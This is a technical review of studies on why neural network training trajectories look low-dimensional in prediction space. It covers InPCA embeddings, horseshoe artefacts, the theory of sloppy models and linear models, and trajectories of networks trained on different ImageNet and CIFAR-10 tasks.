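Statisticians have long called this bent shape a horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found two, one for each party, in the voting records of 401 members of the United States House of Representatives. They defined the distance d between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which the two disagreed, then applied MDS to 1 − e^(−d), which compresses long distances.

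To explain the shape, they placed imaginary members at equal intervals along a line. Given the exact distances, squared as usual, MDS recovers the line. With the compressed distances, the first two coordinates become a sine and a cosine, and the line bends. Their formula for the eigenvalues implies that the first three axes hold about 78% of the total, even though the members differ only in their position along the line.

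Diaconis and colleagues attribute horseshoes to distances that are accurate only between near neighbours. But they also point out that much the same happens if the original distances |i − j| go into the table without being squared. Those distances are accurate at every range, so the bend must come from leaving out the squaring. InPCA also leaves it out. This is appropriate for neighbouring checkpoints, but for a network that learns one image at a time, the distance grows in proportion to the number of images learned, and the path bends.

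The order of points along a horseshoe can still reflect a real order in the data. The members' order mostly agreed with scores that Americans for Democratic Action had calculated from 20 selected votes. A curved training plot can likewise put checkpoints in the right order even if the shape of the curve has no meaning.

Smooth signals cause a related problem. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that PCA produces wave-shaped components from smooth signals, or from copies of a signal shifted in time, even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* and add that very different datasets can have the same principal components, so one cannot tell from the components alone what produced the data. Economists meet a similar problem in series that drift slowly. *Spurious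 Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence* (Gonzalo and Pitarakis, 2020) examines it through the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices.

A simple derivation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of time shifts. Suppose neuron i responds to a signal z(t) with strength aᵢ but is early by a small amount τᵢ. Its response is then

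aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′ is the slope of the signal. There is only one signal, but PCA needs a second axis for the differences in timing. The same argument applies to images that share one learning curve but start along it at different times. The second axis then separates images that the network learns early from those it learns late. That difference is real, but it does not imply a second learning process.

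### Thousands of independent walks need thousands of axes

So far, the objection concerns single paths. The CIFAR-10 result concerns 2,296 runs in one embedding, and independent random walks behave very differently when they are combined. If they start at the same point in a space with enough dimensions, each walk moves in its own directions, at right angles to all the others. The centre of the whole collection stays near the common starting point. Measured from there, a walk's largest axis holds 8/π², or 81%, of that walk's variance. Three axes can cover the main direction of only three walks, so their share of the total is

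3 × 0.81/2,296 = 0.11%

Fifty axes capture 1.8%, and reaching 81% takes about one axis per walk. The explained stress is 0.06% with three axes and 1.1% with fifty. For the CIFAR-10 training predictions, it is 76% with three axes and 98% with fifty, so smoothness alone cannot account for the CIFAR-10 values.

The weights of these networks behave much as this model predicts, since the variance explained by their top few components falls in proportion to the number of random starts. The networks therefore share directions in prediction space that they do not share in weight space. But they also start at the same point there and, if training succeeds, end at the same point, whereas the independent walks have no common endpoint.

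### Shared endpoints alone can produce a high score

A hypothetical set of 2,296 networks can show how much the endpoints matter. Each network learns the images one at a time, in a random order independent of the others. They all start at ignorance and finish at truth, and their checkpoints are evenly spaced by the number of images learned.

The first axis of their embedding follows the fraction of images learned, f. The variance of f is 1/12, in units of the distance from ignorance to truth. A run's squared distance from the average of all runs is f(1 − f), with a mean of 1/6. The total variance is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, and the first axis accounts for one third of it. The other two thirds are spread over thousands of small axes, because each run differs from the average in its own directions.

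These small axes barely affect explained stress. For M runs, their squared eigenvalues sum to about 1/(90M), compared with 1/144 for the first axis, so the score is about 1 − 12/√(90M), or 97% for 2,296 runs.

| Collection of paths | Variance held by three axes | Explained stress of three axes |
|---|---|---|
| One random walk, or one run that learns images one at a time | 83% | 92% |
| 2,296 independent walks from a common start | 0.1% | 0.06% |
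| 2,296 runs from ignorance to truth in separate random orders | 33% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 runs, training images | not reported | 76% |

Networks that share only their endpoints can thus score higher than the real ones, so explained stress alone is not enough to show that the CIFAR-10 networks have anything else in common. Random variation between runs would barely change the score, so the real networks' lower score is not evidence of more such variation. The unexplained stress must lie on further axes with fairly large eigenvalues, and it probably comes from differences between architectures and from the cloud of confidently wrong checkpoints.

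The distances between runs are much better evidence. Halfway through training, two networks with random learning orders disagree on half of the images, so they are 0.576 apart, while each is 0.209 from the midpoint of the geodesic. More generally, if every run leaves the geodesic in its own direction, the distance between two runs should be about twice either run's distance from the geodesic.

Mao and colleagues found that different configurations are about 0.15 apart and that the geodesic is far from all of them. The networks must therefore leave the geodesic in largely the same direction. This comparison uses the original distances rather than axes or eigenvalues, so neither PCA nor MDS could have created the pattern. The claim that many runs share a route survives the objection because the evidence for it is the distances between runs, not the 76%.

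Networks do not need a common starting point to follow this route, since networks that had first learned random labels also joined it. But they were then trained toward the same true labels as the others, so the experiment does not test the effect of a shared target.

### Rebuilding the embedding from four points

Mao and colleagues twice rebuilt the embedding from just four points: ignorance, truth and two intermediate averages. For the average at progress s, they weighted every checkpoint by

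exp(−(s′ − s)²/(2σ²))

where s′ is the checkpoint's own progress and σ is 0.05. Checkpoints within about 0.1 of s therefore supply most of the average.

The first test used AllCNN networks trained with three optimisers, with ten random starts for each optimiser, and took the averages at progress 0.3 and 0.7. The new axes preserved distances between checkpoints about as well as the original axes did, and the leading axes were space-like or time-like in the same order.

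The second test, with averages at 0.2 and 0.8, covered all the architectures but left out the checkpoints far from truth. Its three axes did about as well as the first eight axes of the original embedding, though the comparison somewhat favours the new axes because the original embedding also included the excluded checkpoints. After Mao and colleagues rotated the new embedding to match the original as closely as possible, the remaining difference in position had a root mean square of 0.06, which is small compared with the length of about 1.07 from ignorance to truth.

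A sceptic could say that the three directions behind these points (the straight line, the departure and the arrival) would appear in any set of curved paths. Four points give at most three axes, so finding three is not a discovery about training.

But the averages can represent individual runs only if the runs bend away from the geodesic in the same direction. If the runs learned in random orders, their departures from the geodesic would cancel, and both averages would lie on it. Axes built from those averages would recover only about a third of the distances between checkpoints. Mao and colleagues describe the share that their axes preserve as very high, which suggests that the runs bend in the same direction.

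The same runs supplied both the averages and the distances used to judge them, which is a weakness. A stricter test would compute the averages from some architectures and place the others on the resulting axes. The 2025 analysis that plotted deep networks on axes from linear networks comes closest to this test, and its explained stress was near the original value.

### Looking at one moment of training

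If the trajectories look low-dimensional because they share a long path, comparing the networks at a single point in training should remove the effect. Mao and colleagues trained 200 small networks on synthetic data, starting from confident random predictions. They compared the networks' predictions with one another before training and again after 0.5% of the epochs. The predictions were not low-dimensional at either point, although the complete trajectories were.

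Mao and colleagues present this as further evidence that InPCA can find structure in high-dimensional data, but a sceptic would also expect this result. In the collection with random learning orders, all runs are equally far apart at any given moment, so a slice through 200 of them needs 199 equal axes. The complete trajectories still score highly because the distance from start to finish outweighs the differences within each slice.

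The slices also come from a very early stage, when the networks may still have been close to their random starts. The 200 networks combined 50 sets of starting weights with four training settings. If the settings shared starting weights, as the description suggests, the first slice has only 50 distinct points. Slices from the middle of training would be a better test, because the real runs are furthest from the geodesic there.

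Another of their analyses comes close to such a test. They embedded the CIFAR-10 runs as one point each, using the distance between whole trajectories compared at equal progress, which removes most of the movement from ignorance to truth. Two axes still explained 63.6% of the stress for the training images and 73.7% for the test images. If 1,000 runs were all equally far apart, two axes would explain only 0.1%.

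Differences between runs therefore also fall along shared directions. However, these directions mainly separate architectures, and the experiment included only six. Six tight clusters need at most five axes, so a wider selection of architectures might require more axes. Small differences between random starts could also lie along many further axes without noticeably lowering the explained stress.

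### The missing controls

Mao and colleagues do not report an embedding of artificial paths with the same endpoints as the real ones. Such paths could bend smoothly in random directions between ignorance and truth. For a fair comparison, they would need the same number and spacing of checkpoints as the real runs, and similar distances from the geodesic.

A simpler control could reuse the saved predictions. For each run, a researcher would shuffle the images into a different random order, use that order for all the run's checkpoints, and rename the classes so that the correct labels still match. This would remove only the agreement between runs about individual images. Each run would keep its length, its progress, the distances between its checkpoints, and its distances from ignorance, truth and the geodesic.

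Running InPCA on the shuffled predictions would give a baseline for the 76%. The explained pairwise distance should be more revealing than the explained stress, because stress uses squares, which give little weight to the many small differences between runs. This control needs no new training, and the data and code are public.

Analysing networks at equal progress through training, especially one architecture at a time, would also help. It would show whether the variation that remains after removing the effects of progress and architecture also has a few dominant directions, or whether each random initialization adds its own direction.

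## Why training trajectories stay close to few dimensions

The CIFAR-10 runs leave the geodesic in largely the same direction, whatever the network's design. Mao and colleagues suggest this happens because typical inputs vary mostly along a few directions, because training usually starts near ignorance, and because networks fit the same easy images first. They tested the first two suggestions on artificial data. In 2025 mostly the same group analyzed linear models mathematically and found that all three factors are connected in them.

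### Sloppy models and hyper-ribbons

The explanation based on data borrows an idea from systems biology. Researchers there built models of protein and gene networks with many unknown reaction rates, and found that they could change most combinations of the rates enormously without affecting the predictions. The Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for each parameter, measures how sensitive the predictions are to such changes. Each eigenvalue is the squared Fisher length of a unit step along one combination of parameters. In models like these, called sloppy models, the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, and each is smaller than the one before by about the same factor. Quinn and colleagues give other examples, including models of radioactive decay and power networks.

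These eigenvalues depend on the units used for each parameter, but the widths of the model manifold do not. Quinn and colleagues measure these widths by following geodesics across the manifold to its edges. In sloppy models, the widths also shrink by a roughly constant factor from each one to the next, which makes the manifold a hyper-ribbon.

For models that predict a smooth curve, the smoothness itself limits the widths. Suppose a model predicts

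y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …

with every coefficient between −1 and 1, and an experimenter measures y at times between −0.5 and 0.5. The term with tᵏ can then change a prediction by at most 1/2ᵏ, and all the terms after the first ten together add at most 1/512. Even a model with a thousand parameters can therefore make hardly any predictions that ten coefficients could not.

Deep networks have no such limit, since they can fit random labels. Mao and colleagues therefore argue in the 2025 paper that the networks' training paths are low-dimensional because of the task, not because the networks lack flexibility.

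### Sloppy data

Data can be sloppy in the same sense. The input correlation matrix records how strongly each pair of input features, such as two pixels, varies together. Its eigenvalues measure how much the data varies along each principal direction. Mao and colleagues computed these eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 pixels, for the language model BERT's internal activations on short passages of text, and for one-second recordings of birds. In all three, the eigenvalues dropped sharply at first and then spread almost evenly over a very large range on a logarithmic scale.

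The Fisher information matrices of trained networks have a similar spectrum, which Mao attributes in the thesis to the inputs. But the labels also affect this spectrum. When networks were trained on handwritten digits with random labels for 20%, 40% or 60% of the images, their Fisher spectra became less sloppy and the largest eigenvalues grew, although the images stayed the same. A steep input spectrum therefore does not fully determine the shape of the Fisher spectrum. The Fisher spectrum also can't determine the shape of a training path, because it describes only small changes around one setting of the weights.

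### A common start and a common order

Starting near ignorance removes one source of difference between runs, but it does not explain why they stay together afterwards. The AllCNN networks that had first learned random labels also joined the common path, so runs do not need a common start to reach it.

A shared learning order would keep training runs close together. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall reported in *Let's agree to agree* (2020) that neural networks share a classification order on real datasets. Mao and colleagues cite this among the earlier signs that training explores few dimensions. Their own CIFAR-10 evidence of a shared order is less direct, because they report distances between runs, not when each network learns each image.

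Bhattacharyya distances allow a rough estimate of how much two networks overlap in the images they have learned. Suppose each has learned half of the images completely and gives every class equal probability on the rest. If the networks are 0.15 apart, which is typical of two configurations, they disagree on 0.15/1.151, or 13%, of the images, where 1.151 is the distance on an image that only one of them has learned. Each network has then learned about 87% of the images the other has learned, compared with 50% if they learned the images in independent orders. Real predictions change more gradually, so this only illustrates how much agreement such a distance implies.

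Mao and colleagues found that the convolutional networks are generally correct on the same test images, which gives some further support to the idea that networks learn images in a shared order. But this idea nearly restates the finding it should explain, because networks that have learned the same images at equal progress are bound to make similar predictions. It leaves unexplained why the same images are easy for so many different networks.

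### Training on artificial data

Mao and colleagues trained networks on artificial inputs to separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point. Each input was a list of 200 random Gaussian numbers, the i-th with variance 50c·e^(−ci), where c controls how steeply the variances fall.

| | Sloppy inputs, c = 0.5 | Nearly isotropic inputs, c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest variance ÷ smallest | 10⁴³ | 1.22 |
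| Share of variance in the ten leading directions | 99.3% | 5.5% |

A randomly initialised "teacher" network with one hidden layer of 50 units assigned each input to one of five classes. Mao and colleagues trained "student" networks with one or two hidden layers of 512 units to predict these labels, using 5,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. They used SGD with or without Nesterov's acceleration, two batch sizes, and either no weight decay or a small amount. They trained each of the 16 combinations from ten random starts and counted the resulting 160 runs as separate configurations.

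Both sloppy and non-sloppy inputs gave low-dimensional paths, on the training and the test examples. The explained stress of ten axes is given as 87% in the main text and as reaching 99% in the appendix, with no explanation for the difference. Explained stress was slightly lower for the sloppy inputs, which have a steep spectrum, than for the non-sloppy ones. This is evidence against a steep spectrum being the only cause of the low dimensionality.

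In the plots, the paths of different configurations separated more clearly when the inputs were nearly isotropic. Architecture mattered less when the inputs were sloppy, meaning that they varied much more in some directions than in others. But the sloppy runs spread out more near the truth, mainly because of the networks trained with Nesterov's acceleration. Mao and colleagues suggest that its momentum overshoots more unevenly with sloppy inputs.

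In a second test, the networks started from confident random predictions because their initial weights were drawn without the usual scaling down. There were ten such starting regions, or "corners". Each embedding contained 200 runs, which came from one corner in one case and from up to ten in others. All the networks had one hidden layer.

For runs started from ten corners, ten axes still gave an explained stress of 85%. The first few axes explained more when the runs came from fewer corners, so spreading out the starting points added dimensions. Runs from different corners quickly merged before heading to the truth when the inputs were sloppy. They stayed more clearly separated with isotropic inputs, and three axes explained less than they did with sloppy inputs.

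The spectrum therefore seems to matter most when the starts are far apart. A shared start and target alone can give runs a high explained stress on any data. Better evidence that sloppy data draw paths together is that runs from different corners merge, though that evidence comes only from small networks and Gaussian inputs.

### Gradient descent, one pattern at a time

Linear models are simple enough to show how the data and the initial weights together shape the training trajectory. In their 2025 analysis, Mao and colleagues consider n training inputs, each a list of d numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to predict a single output. The targets come from the same formula with unknown true weights. Because there are more weights than inputs, many settings of the weights fit the targets exactly.

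Training minimises the squared error by gradient descent. Let r be the list of n errors, one for each input, with each error equal to the prediction minus the target. A step of size α changes the weights by −(α/n) Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ. This changes the prediction for input i by −(α/n) Σⱼ rⱼ(xⱼ·xᵢ), where the dot stands for the inner product. With these products collected in a matrix K, whose entries are Kᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ/n, the errors follow the rule

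r(t + 1) = (I − αK) r(t)

where I is the identity matrix. K has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the input correlation matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of errors across the training inputs, and a training step shrinks the pattern without changing its shape. If a is the size of a pattern and λ its eigenvalue, then

a(t) = (1 − αλ)ᵗ a(0)

The patterns do not affect one another, and those with large eigenvalues disappear first.

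Mao and colleagues make the data sloppy by setting the eigenvalues to 1, e^(−c), e^(−2c) and so on. They draw the true weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ∗ and the initial weights from one with standard deviation σ_w. When σ_w is small, the initial predictions are all close to zero, which corresponds to starting near ignorance.

### An example with two eigenvalues

In an example with two patterns, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1 and the step size is 0.5. Each step halves the error in the fast pattern and cuts the error in the slow one by 5%. The typical size of the target in each pattern is σ∗√λ, so with σ∗ = 1 the targets are 1 and 0.316. (As in the paper, this formula leaves out a factor of n that applies equally to the targets and the random starts.) If training starts with all weights at zero, the errors shrink as follows.

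| Steps | Error in the fast pattern | Error in the slow pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.245 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.113 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.024 |

Every run that starts with zero weights follows this path. The path bends because the run moves mostly along the fast pattern at first and then almost entirely along the slow one. Natural gradient descent would shrink both errors by the same factor at each step and go straight to the target. Ordinary gradient descent and uneven eigenvalues are therefore enough to bend every run in the same direction.

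The example also gives a reason why different runs learn inputs in a shared order. If an input's target consists mainly of fast patterns, the error on that input becomes small early in every run. In this model, easy inputs are those whose targets follow the directions in which the data vary most.

Random starting weights scatter the runs around the shared path. The variance of the starting predictions in each pattern is σ_w²λ, so the slow pattern starts with a tenth of the fast pattern's variance, but its errors last about ten times as long. The next table shows the variance summed over the first T checkpoints, for σ_w = 1 and one checkpoint per step.

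| Checkpoints T | Scatter in the fast pattern | Scatter in the slow pattern | Share of the slow pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 10 | 1.33 | 0.66 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.33 | 1.03 | 43% |

Longer training therefore spreads the scatter more evenly across both dimensions, but a steeper spectrum slows this down. For example, if the slow eigenvalue were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the slow pattern's share after 100 checkpoints would be 32%.

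The full PCA depends on the size of the scatter relative to the shared path. With 100 checkpoints and eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1, the second principal axis accounts for 20% of the variance if all runs start at zero. Its share is 23% when σ∗ is three times σ_w, 34% when they are equal, and 42% when σ_w is three times σ∗.

### The boundaries of the hyper-ribbon region

With many patterns, the same calculation leads to the covariance matrix that PCA decomposes. For a large number of random starts, Mao and colleagues write it as

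P(T) = (1/T) Σₜ (I − αK)ᵗ (σ_w²K + yyᵀ) (I − αK)ᵗ − m mᵀ

y is the vector of targets, m is the mean error over all runs and steps, and the sum runs over the first T steps. The σ_w²K term comes from the spread of starting points, and the yyᵀ term comes from the path that all runs share. Subtracting m mᵀ centres the data, and this centring matters less as training gets longer.

The eigenvalues of the shared part fall quickly, however long training lasts. Mao and colleagues prove this with results from control theory, where engineers use a matrix of the same form to replace a complicated system with a simpler one. Let ρ be defined by

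ρ = exp(π² / (2 log(8λ₁/λₙ − 4)))

where λ₁ and λₙ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K. Eigenvalue number 1 + 2i of the shared part is then less than 4ρ^(−2i) times the first. With 50 inputs and c = 0.2, ρ is about 1.5, so the eleventh eigenvalue is at most 6.3% of the first and the twenty-first at most 0.1%. In their numerical experiments the eigenvalues fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

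The scatter behaves differently. Its eigenvalues are nearly equal for all the patterns that training has had time to learn, and they fall steeply after that. The number of learned patterns is roughly

log(2αT)/c

For α = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this gives about 9 patterns after 100 steps and 18 after 10,000. With c = 0.1, it gives 46 and 92, if there are at least that many inputs. When σ_w is small, the shared path determines the large eigenvalues of the full matrix, and the scatter determines the small ones.

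A steeper spectrum therefore has two opposite effects. The starts scatter over fewer patterns, but the bound on the shared part weakens because λ₁/λₙ grows and ρ moves closer to 1. So data with a flatter spectrum does not always give trajectories with more dimensions.

Mao and colleagues mapped how many axes it takes to capture 95% of the variance as they varied the slope c of the data's spectrum, the training time T and the ratio σ∗/σ_w. At a ratio of 4.38, few axes are enough for most slopes and training times. The exception is a band along which log T rises in proportion to c and the number of learned patterns stays about the same. At a ratio of 0.33, runs on data with a nearly flat spectrum need many axes at any training time. Above a ratio of about 9, fewer than three axes are enough throughout a continuous region.

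Few axes are also enough for steep data when training is short, because the networks have not yet learned the slow patterns and so do not yet differ in how they learn them. These patterns make up little of the targets, so the average error can be small long before the networks finish learning them.

The later paper places most of the CIFAR-10 experiments in the region with steep data and a small initial scatter. It also describes the hyper-ribbon from earlier experiments with distant starts as not low-dimensional. This contradicts the earlier paper, in which both the runs from ten corners and the AllCNN runs from random labels had a high explained stress on ten axes or fewer. The earlier results agree with the theory only in the weaker sense that the first few axes explained less when the starts were more spread out.

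### Noise, weight decay and kernels

Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a batch of b inputs, which adds noise. Mao and colleagues bound the large eigenvalues, relative to the first, by

4ρ^(−(i−1)) + (σ_w²/α + α/b)/‖y‖²

where ‖y‖² is the sum of the squared targets. Without noise, the term α/b is absent. If the step size rises in proportion to the batch size, α/b stays the same, and doubling both halves σ_w²/α. To keep the same bound, the variance of the starting weights would have to double.

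The paper describes the noise as depending on the state of the model, but the covariance it uses depends only on the inputs. In this setup the model can fit every target exactly. When it does, no batch has any error to produce a step, so the true noise vanishes. The bound therefore probably overstates the effect of noise late in training.

To include weight decay, the analysis adds the decay strength to every eigenvalue of K and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. But weight decay also pulls the predictions towards zero, so the errors settle at a nonzero value. The calculation omits the constant term for this effect.

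The extension to kernel machines matters more because they can learn curved functions of the input. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and an error on one input changes the prediction for the other in proportion to this similarity. The errors follow the same rule as before, with Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ)/n, so the analysis still applies. K can have a steep spectrum even if the input correlations do not. However, this may not explain the low dimension on isotropic data, because Mao and colleagues cite a result that such matrices closely resemble the ordinary correlation matrix when inputs have many dimensions.

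To imitate an experiment with several architectures, they combine runs from M different kernels. The eigenvalues still decay, but the bound falls about M times more slowly, so with six kernels it takes six axes to lower the bound as much as one axis does with one kernel. They conclude that the CIFAR-10 result can arise only if the "effective kernels" of all the networks have quickly decaying eigenvalues. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an upper bound shows that quick decay is sufficient for a low dimension, not that it is necessary.

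### Networks that learn features

For a neural network, the matrix K is called the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a training step that corrects the prediction for one input changes the prediction for another. In very wide networks with suitable initial weights, K hardly changes during training, so the linear analysis describes the network well. This is called lazy training. But a network whose K stays fixed does not learn new features, and Mao notes that many researchers attribute the success of deep learning to feature learning.

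Adding a second layer to a linear model is enough to make K change during training. Suppose the model multiplies its input x by a weight v and then by a weight u. The model can still represent only the functions that a single weight could, but K is now proportional to u² + v². If both weights grow from 0.1 to 1 as the model learns, K becomes 100 times as large, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up.

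The thesis claims that K stays constant if the two layers begin in balance, as they do here. Its argument shows only that the difference between the layers stays constant, so both can still grow together, as in this example.

In larger networks, the eigenvectors of K can also rotate during training, so the errors no longer split into independent patterns. The linear theory cannot predict when a network will learn a pattern that depends on features it has not yet developed. The linear networks on CIFAR-10 followed much of the common path even though their features were fixed, but feature learning may still change the finer differences between architectures.

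### Softmax in place of squared error

The CIFAR-10 classifiers have softmax outputs and train on cross-entropy, so the gradient depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct labels. The probabilities are a nonlinear function of the scores. A change in one pattern therefore affects how fast the others change, so the patterns can no longer be solved separately, even if K is constant.

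The difference is already large for a single input with two classes. Let z be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, starting at 0. With very small steps, z grows at the rate λ(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability of the correct class. Solving this gives

z + eᶻ = 1 + λt

Under cross-entropy, the probability of the wrong class is still 10% at λt = 10 and 1% at λt = 100. Under squared error, only 0.005% of the initial error would remain at λt = 10. With cross-entropy, the network therefore never quite finishes learning the fast patterns, which keep changing while it learns the slow ones.

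The boundaries in the linear theory are also based on the number of axes that hold 95% of the Euclidean variance, and no rule converts them into the explained stress of an InPCA embedding of softmax networks.

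## Networks trained on different tasks

Networks can share a prediction space only if they assign probabilities to the same classes. A network trained on dogs might give probabilities for 118 kinds of dog, and one trained on vehicles for 72 kinds. Even on the same photograph, their outputs are distributions over different classes, so the Bhattacharyya distance between them is undefined. The CIFAR-10 experiment avoided this problem because all its classifiers used the same ten classes. Ramesh and colleagues (2023) solved it by replacing each network's last layer.

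### A new classifier from class averages

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called features. The final layer, itself called the classifier, multiplies the features by one weight vector per class to produce the raw scores. Ramesh and colleagues keep the backbone and discard the final layer. For each class c of the new task, they add up the features of labelled images from that class and scale the sum to length 1:

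w_c = h_c / ‖h_c‖, where h_c = Σ φ(x) over images x of class c

The new score for class c is the inner product of w_c and φ(x), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This technique is called imprinting.

For example, suppose a backbone produces two features. Two photographs of ships have features (1, 2) and (2, 2), which add up to (3, 4), so the weight vector for ships is (0.6, 0.8). Two photographs of trucks have features (2, 0) and (3, 0), so the vector for trucks is (1, 0). An image with features (1, 2) scores 2.2 for "ship" and 1 for "truck", and the probability of "ship" is 0.77.

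Imprinting approximates the training of a new final layer. The log-probability that such a layer gives to the images of class c is

Σ w_c·φ(x) − Σ log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·φ(x))

For weights of length 1, the first sum is largest when w_c points along the summed features, which is the imprinting rule. The rule leaves out the second sum, which penalises weights that also give high scores to images of other classes. Ramesh and colleagues report that imprinted weights are nearly as accurate as the best possible ones, but they give no figures. Training a new layer for each of thousands of checkpoints would have been cumbersome.

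Mapping the dog network to the vehicle task would give a different distance from mapping the vehicle network to the dog task, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of tasks. The researchers therefore map every network to the union of all the tasks, which is all ten classes for CIFAR-10 and all 1,000 for ImageNet. Mao, whose 2025 thesis largely restates the study in a chapter on multiple tasks, makes explicit the assumption that the classes of every task belong to one larger set.

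### Thirty runs in one picture

The main experiment used the ResNet-50 architecture and six sets of labels from ImageNet. These were all 1,000 classes, 333 classes chosen at random, dogs, vertebrates, "instrumentality" (a group that includes vehicles, devices and clothing) and, according to the plot's legend, random labels. The procedure had four steps:

1. Train five networks per task from different random starts and save 61 checkpoints of each, 1,830 in all.
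2. Give every checkpoint an imprinted classifier for all 1,000 classes and record its predictions on the test images.
3. Compute each checkpoint's progress from ignorance to truth, interpolate between checkpoints, and average the five runs of each task at 100 evenly spaced values of progress.
4. Embed the 1,830 checkpoints and the 600 averages together with InPCA.

The "2430 models" in the paper's list of findings are therefore 1,830 saved networks and 600 averages. Two further experiments applied the same approach to other tasks and training methods.

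| Experiment | Data | Explained stress of three axes |
|---|---|---|
| Six sets of labels | ImageNet | 80.02% |
| Eight tasks from a word hierarchy | ImageNet | 78.72% |
| Supervised learning and episodic meta-learning | CIFAR-10 | 40.96% |

The distances between trajectories are again better evidence than the high ImageNet scores, because 30 networks that shared only their endpoints and learned the images in separate random orders would also score about 78% on three axes.

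### Progress on classes outside the training task

A network trained only on dogs made 63.38% as much progress toward the truth on the whole of ImageNet as a network trained on all the classes. One trained on 333 random classes made 92% as much.

The difference between 63% and 92% seems to reflect the variety of the training classes as well as their number. The slides for Ramesh, Mao and colleagues' conference talk, *Picture of the space of typical learnable tasks*, list 337 classes of vertebrates and 358 of instrumentality, close to the random set's 333. Training on either of these led to less progress on unseen classes than training on the random set did. A random third of ImageNet contains about 39 kinds of dog along with animals and objects of most other kinds, so few of the remaining classes are entirely unlike the training data.

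Networks trained on different tasks followed similar trajectories early in training, then separated and ended at different points. The dog networks left the vertebrate path early but seemed to end near a point that the vertebrate networks had passed partway through training.

### Comparison with a word hierarchy

ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning. Ramesh and colleagues trained networks on seven branches of this hierarchy and on all of ImageNet, then compared the average trajectories. At each value of progress, they divided the Bhattacharyya distance between two averages by the mean of the two tube radii, where a tube's radius is the distance from the average to the furthest of its five runs. A ratio below 1 means the two tubes overlap.

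The trajectories for dogs, birds and reptiles were closer to one another than to those for invertebrates. Those for instrumentality and conveyance (vehicles) were also close together. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the trajectories recover part of the WordNet tree.

Some of this agreement follows from the way they built the tasks. Conveyance is a branch of instrumentality, so the networks trained on instrumentality also trained on every class of conveyance. The result for dogs, birds and reptiles is more informative because these tasks share no classes. The number of classes does not easily explain it either, since there are 59 classes of birds and 61 of invertebrates. But animals that are close in WordNet also tend to look alike, so the networks may have picked up visual similarity alone. Ramesh and colleagues do not measure how well the whole set of distances fits the tree.

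One comparison fits the tree poorly. For more than 60% of the way, the vertebrate networks were at least as close to the conveyance networks as the networks trained on all of ImageNet were, although ImageNet includes every conveyance class and the vertebrate task includes none. Early training seems to produce features useful for most photographs, and the relations between tasks become visible later.

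### Episodes, unlabelled images and fine-tuning

The experiments on training methods used CIFAR-10. In episodic meta-learning, the network trains on small tasks called episodes. In each episode, it averages the features of some labelled images from each class and learns to match other images to the right average. With five classes per episode, the trajectory stayed close to that of ordinary supervised learning for almost all of training and ended at similar predictions.

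The networks whose path was about 40 times as long as the supervised one were trained with only two classes per episode and did not reach good accuracy on all ten classes, so the claim that both methods arrive at similar models holds only for the larger episodes. The meta-learning runs also lasted about 750 epochs, compared with 100 for supervised learning, which gave their fluctuations more time to add to the length. Ramesh and colleagues also attribute the low explained stress of 40.96% to these fluctuations.

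Contrastive learning trains a network, without labels, to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. Ramesh and colleagues tested two methods that train on unlabelled images, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. They also tested FixMatch, a semi-supervised method, with 2,500 labelled and 47,500 unlabelled images. They describe all three trajectories as similar to the supervised one. FixMatch's trajectory started furthest from it but came closer later.

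The SimCLR and supervised trajectories were similar only in a loose sense. They were about 20 tube radii apart, far above the value of 1 at which the bundles would overlap. The Bhattacharyya distance behaves like a squared length, so this is about 4.5 times the radius as a length. The networks also differed in architecture and optimizer, since the SimCLR network was a ResNet-18 trained with Adam and the supervised one was a wider residual network trained with SGD.

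A cleaner comparison uses only SimCLR, which Ramesh and colleagues trained on three separate pairs of classes: airplanes and automobiles, birds and cats, and ships and trucks. The three trajectories stayed close together. For almost half of the way, they were only about 5 tube radii from SimCLR trained on all ten classes, whereas supervised training on two classes led much further away. Without labels, training does not push the network to keep only the features that separate one pair. But the two-class SimCLR networks stopped well short of truth, so images from the other classes still mattered.

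In a final experiment, Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on two of the ten classes. Networks taken from early in training moved far from the supervised path, and some lost progress on the ten-class task. Fully trained networks hardly moved, which is unsurprising because they already fit all the training images and had little error left to correct on the two classes.

The tube radius is a poor unit for these fine-tuning runs. Some of the normalised distances plotted in Mao's thesis reach tens of millions, presumably because the runs in a group were almost identical and the radius was close to zero.

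### The classifier's share of the geometry

Each of these distances compares backbones combined with imprinted classifiers rather than the networks' original outputs. The classifiers affect the result in several ways.

Because the weight vectors have length 1, the length of the features determines how far apart the scores are, which affects the network's confidence. Doubling the length of all the features in the ship and truck example would leave the weight vectors unchanged but raise the probability of "ship" from 0.77 to 0.92. With 1,000 classes the effect can be very large. The table assumes a perfect backbone, in which every image's features point exactly along its class vector and the class vectors are at right angles to one another.

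| Length of the features | Accuracy | Probability of the correct class | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| 5 | 100% | 13% | 0.22 |
| 7 | 100% | 52% | 0.50 |
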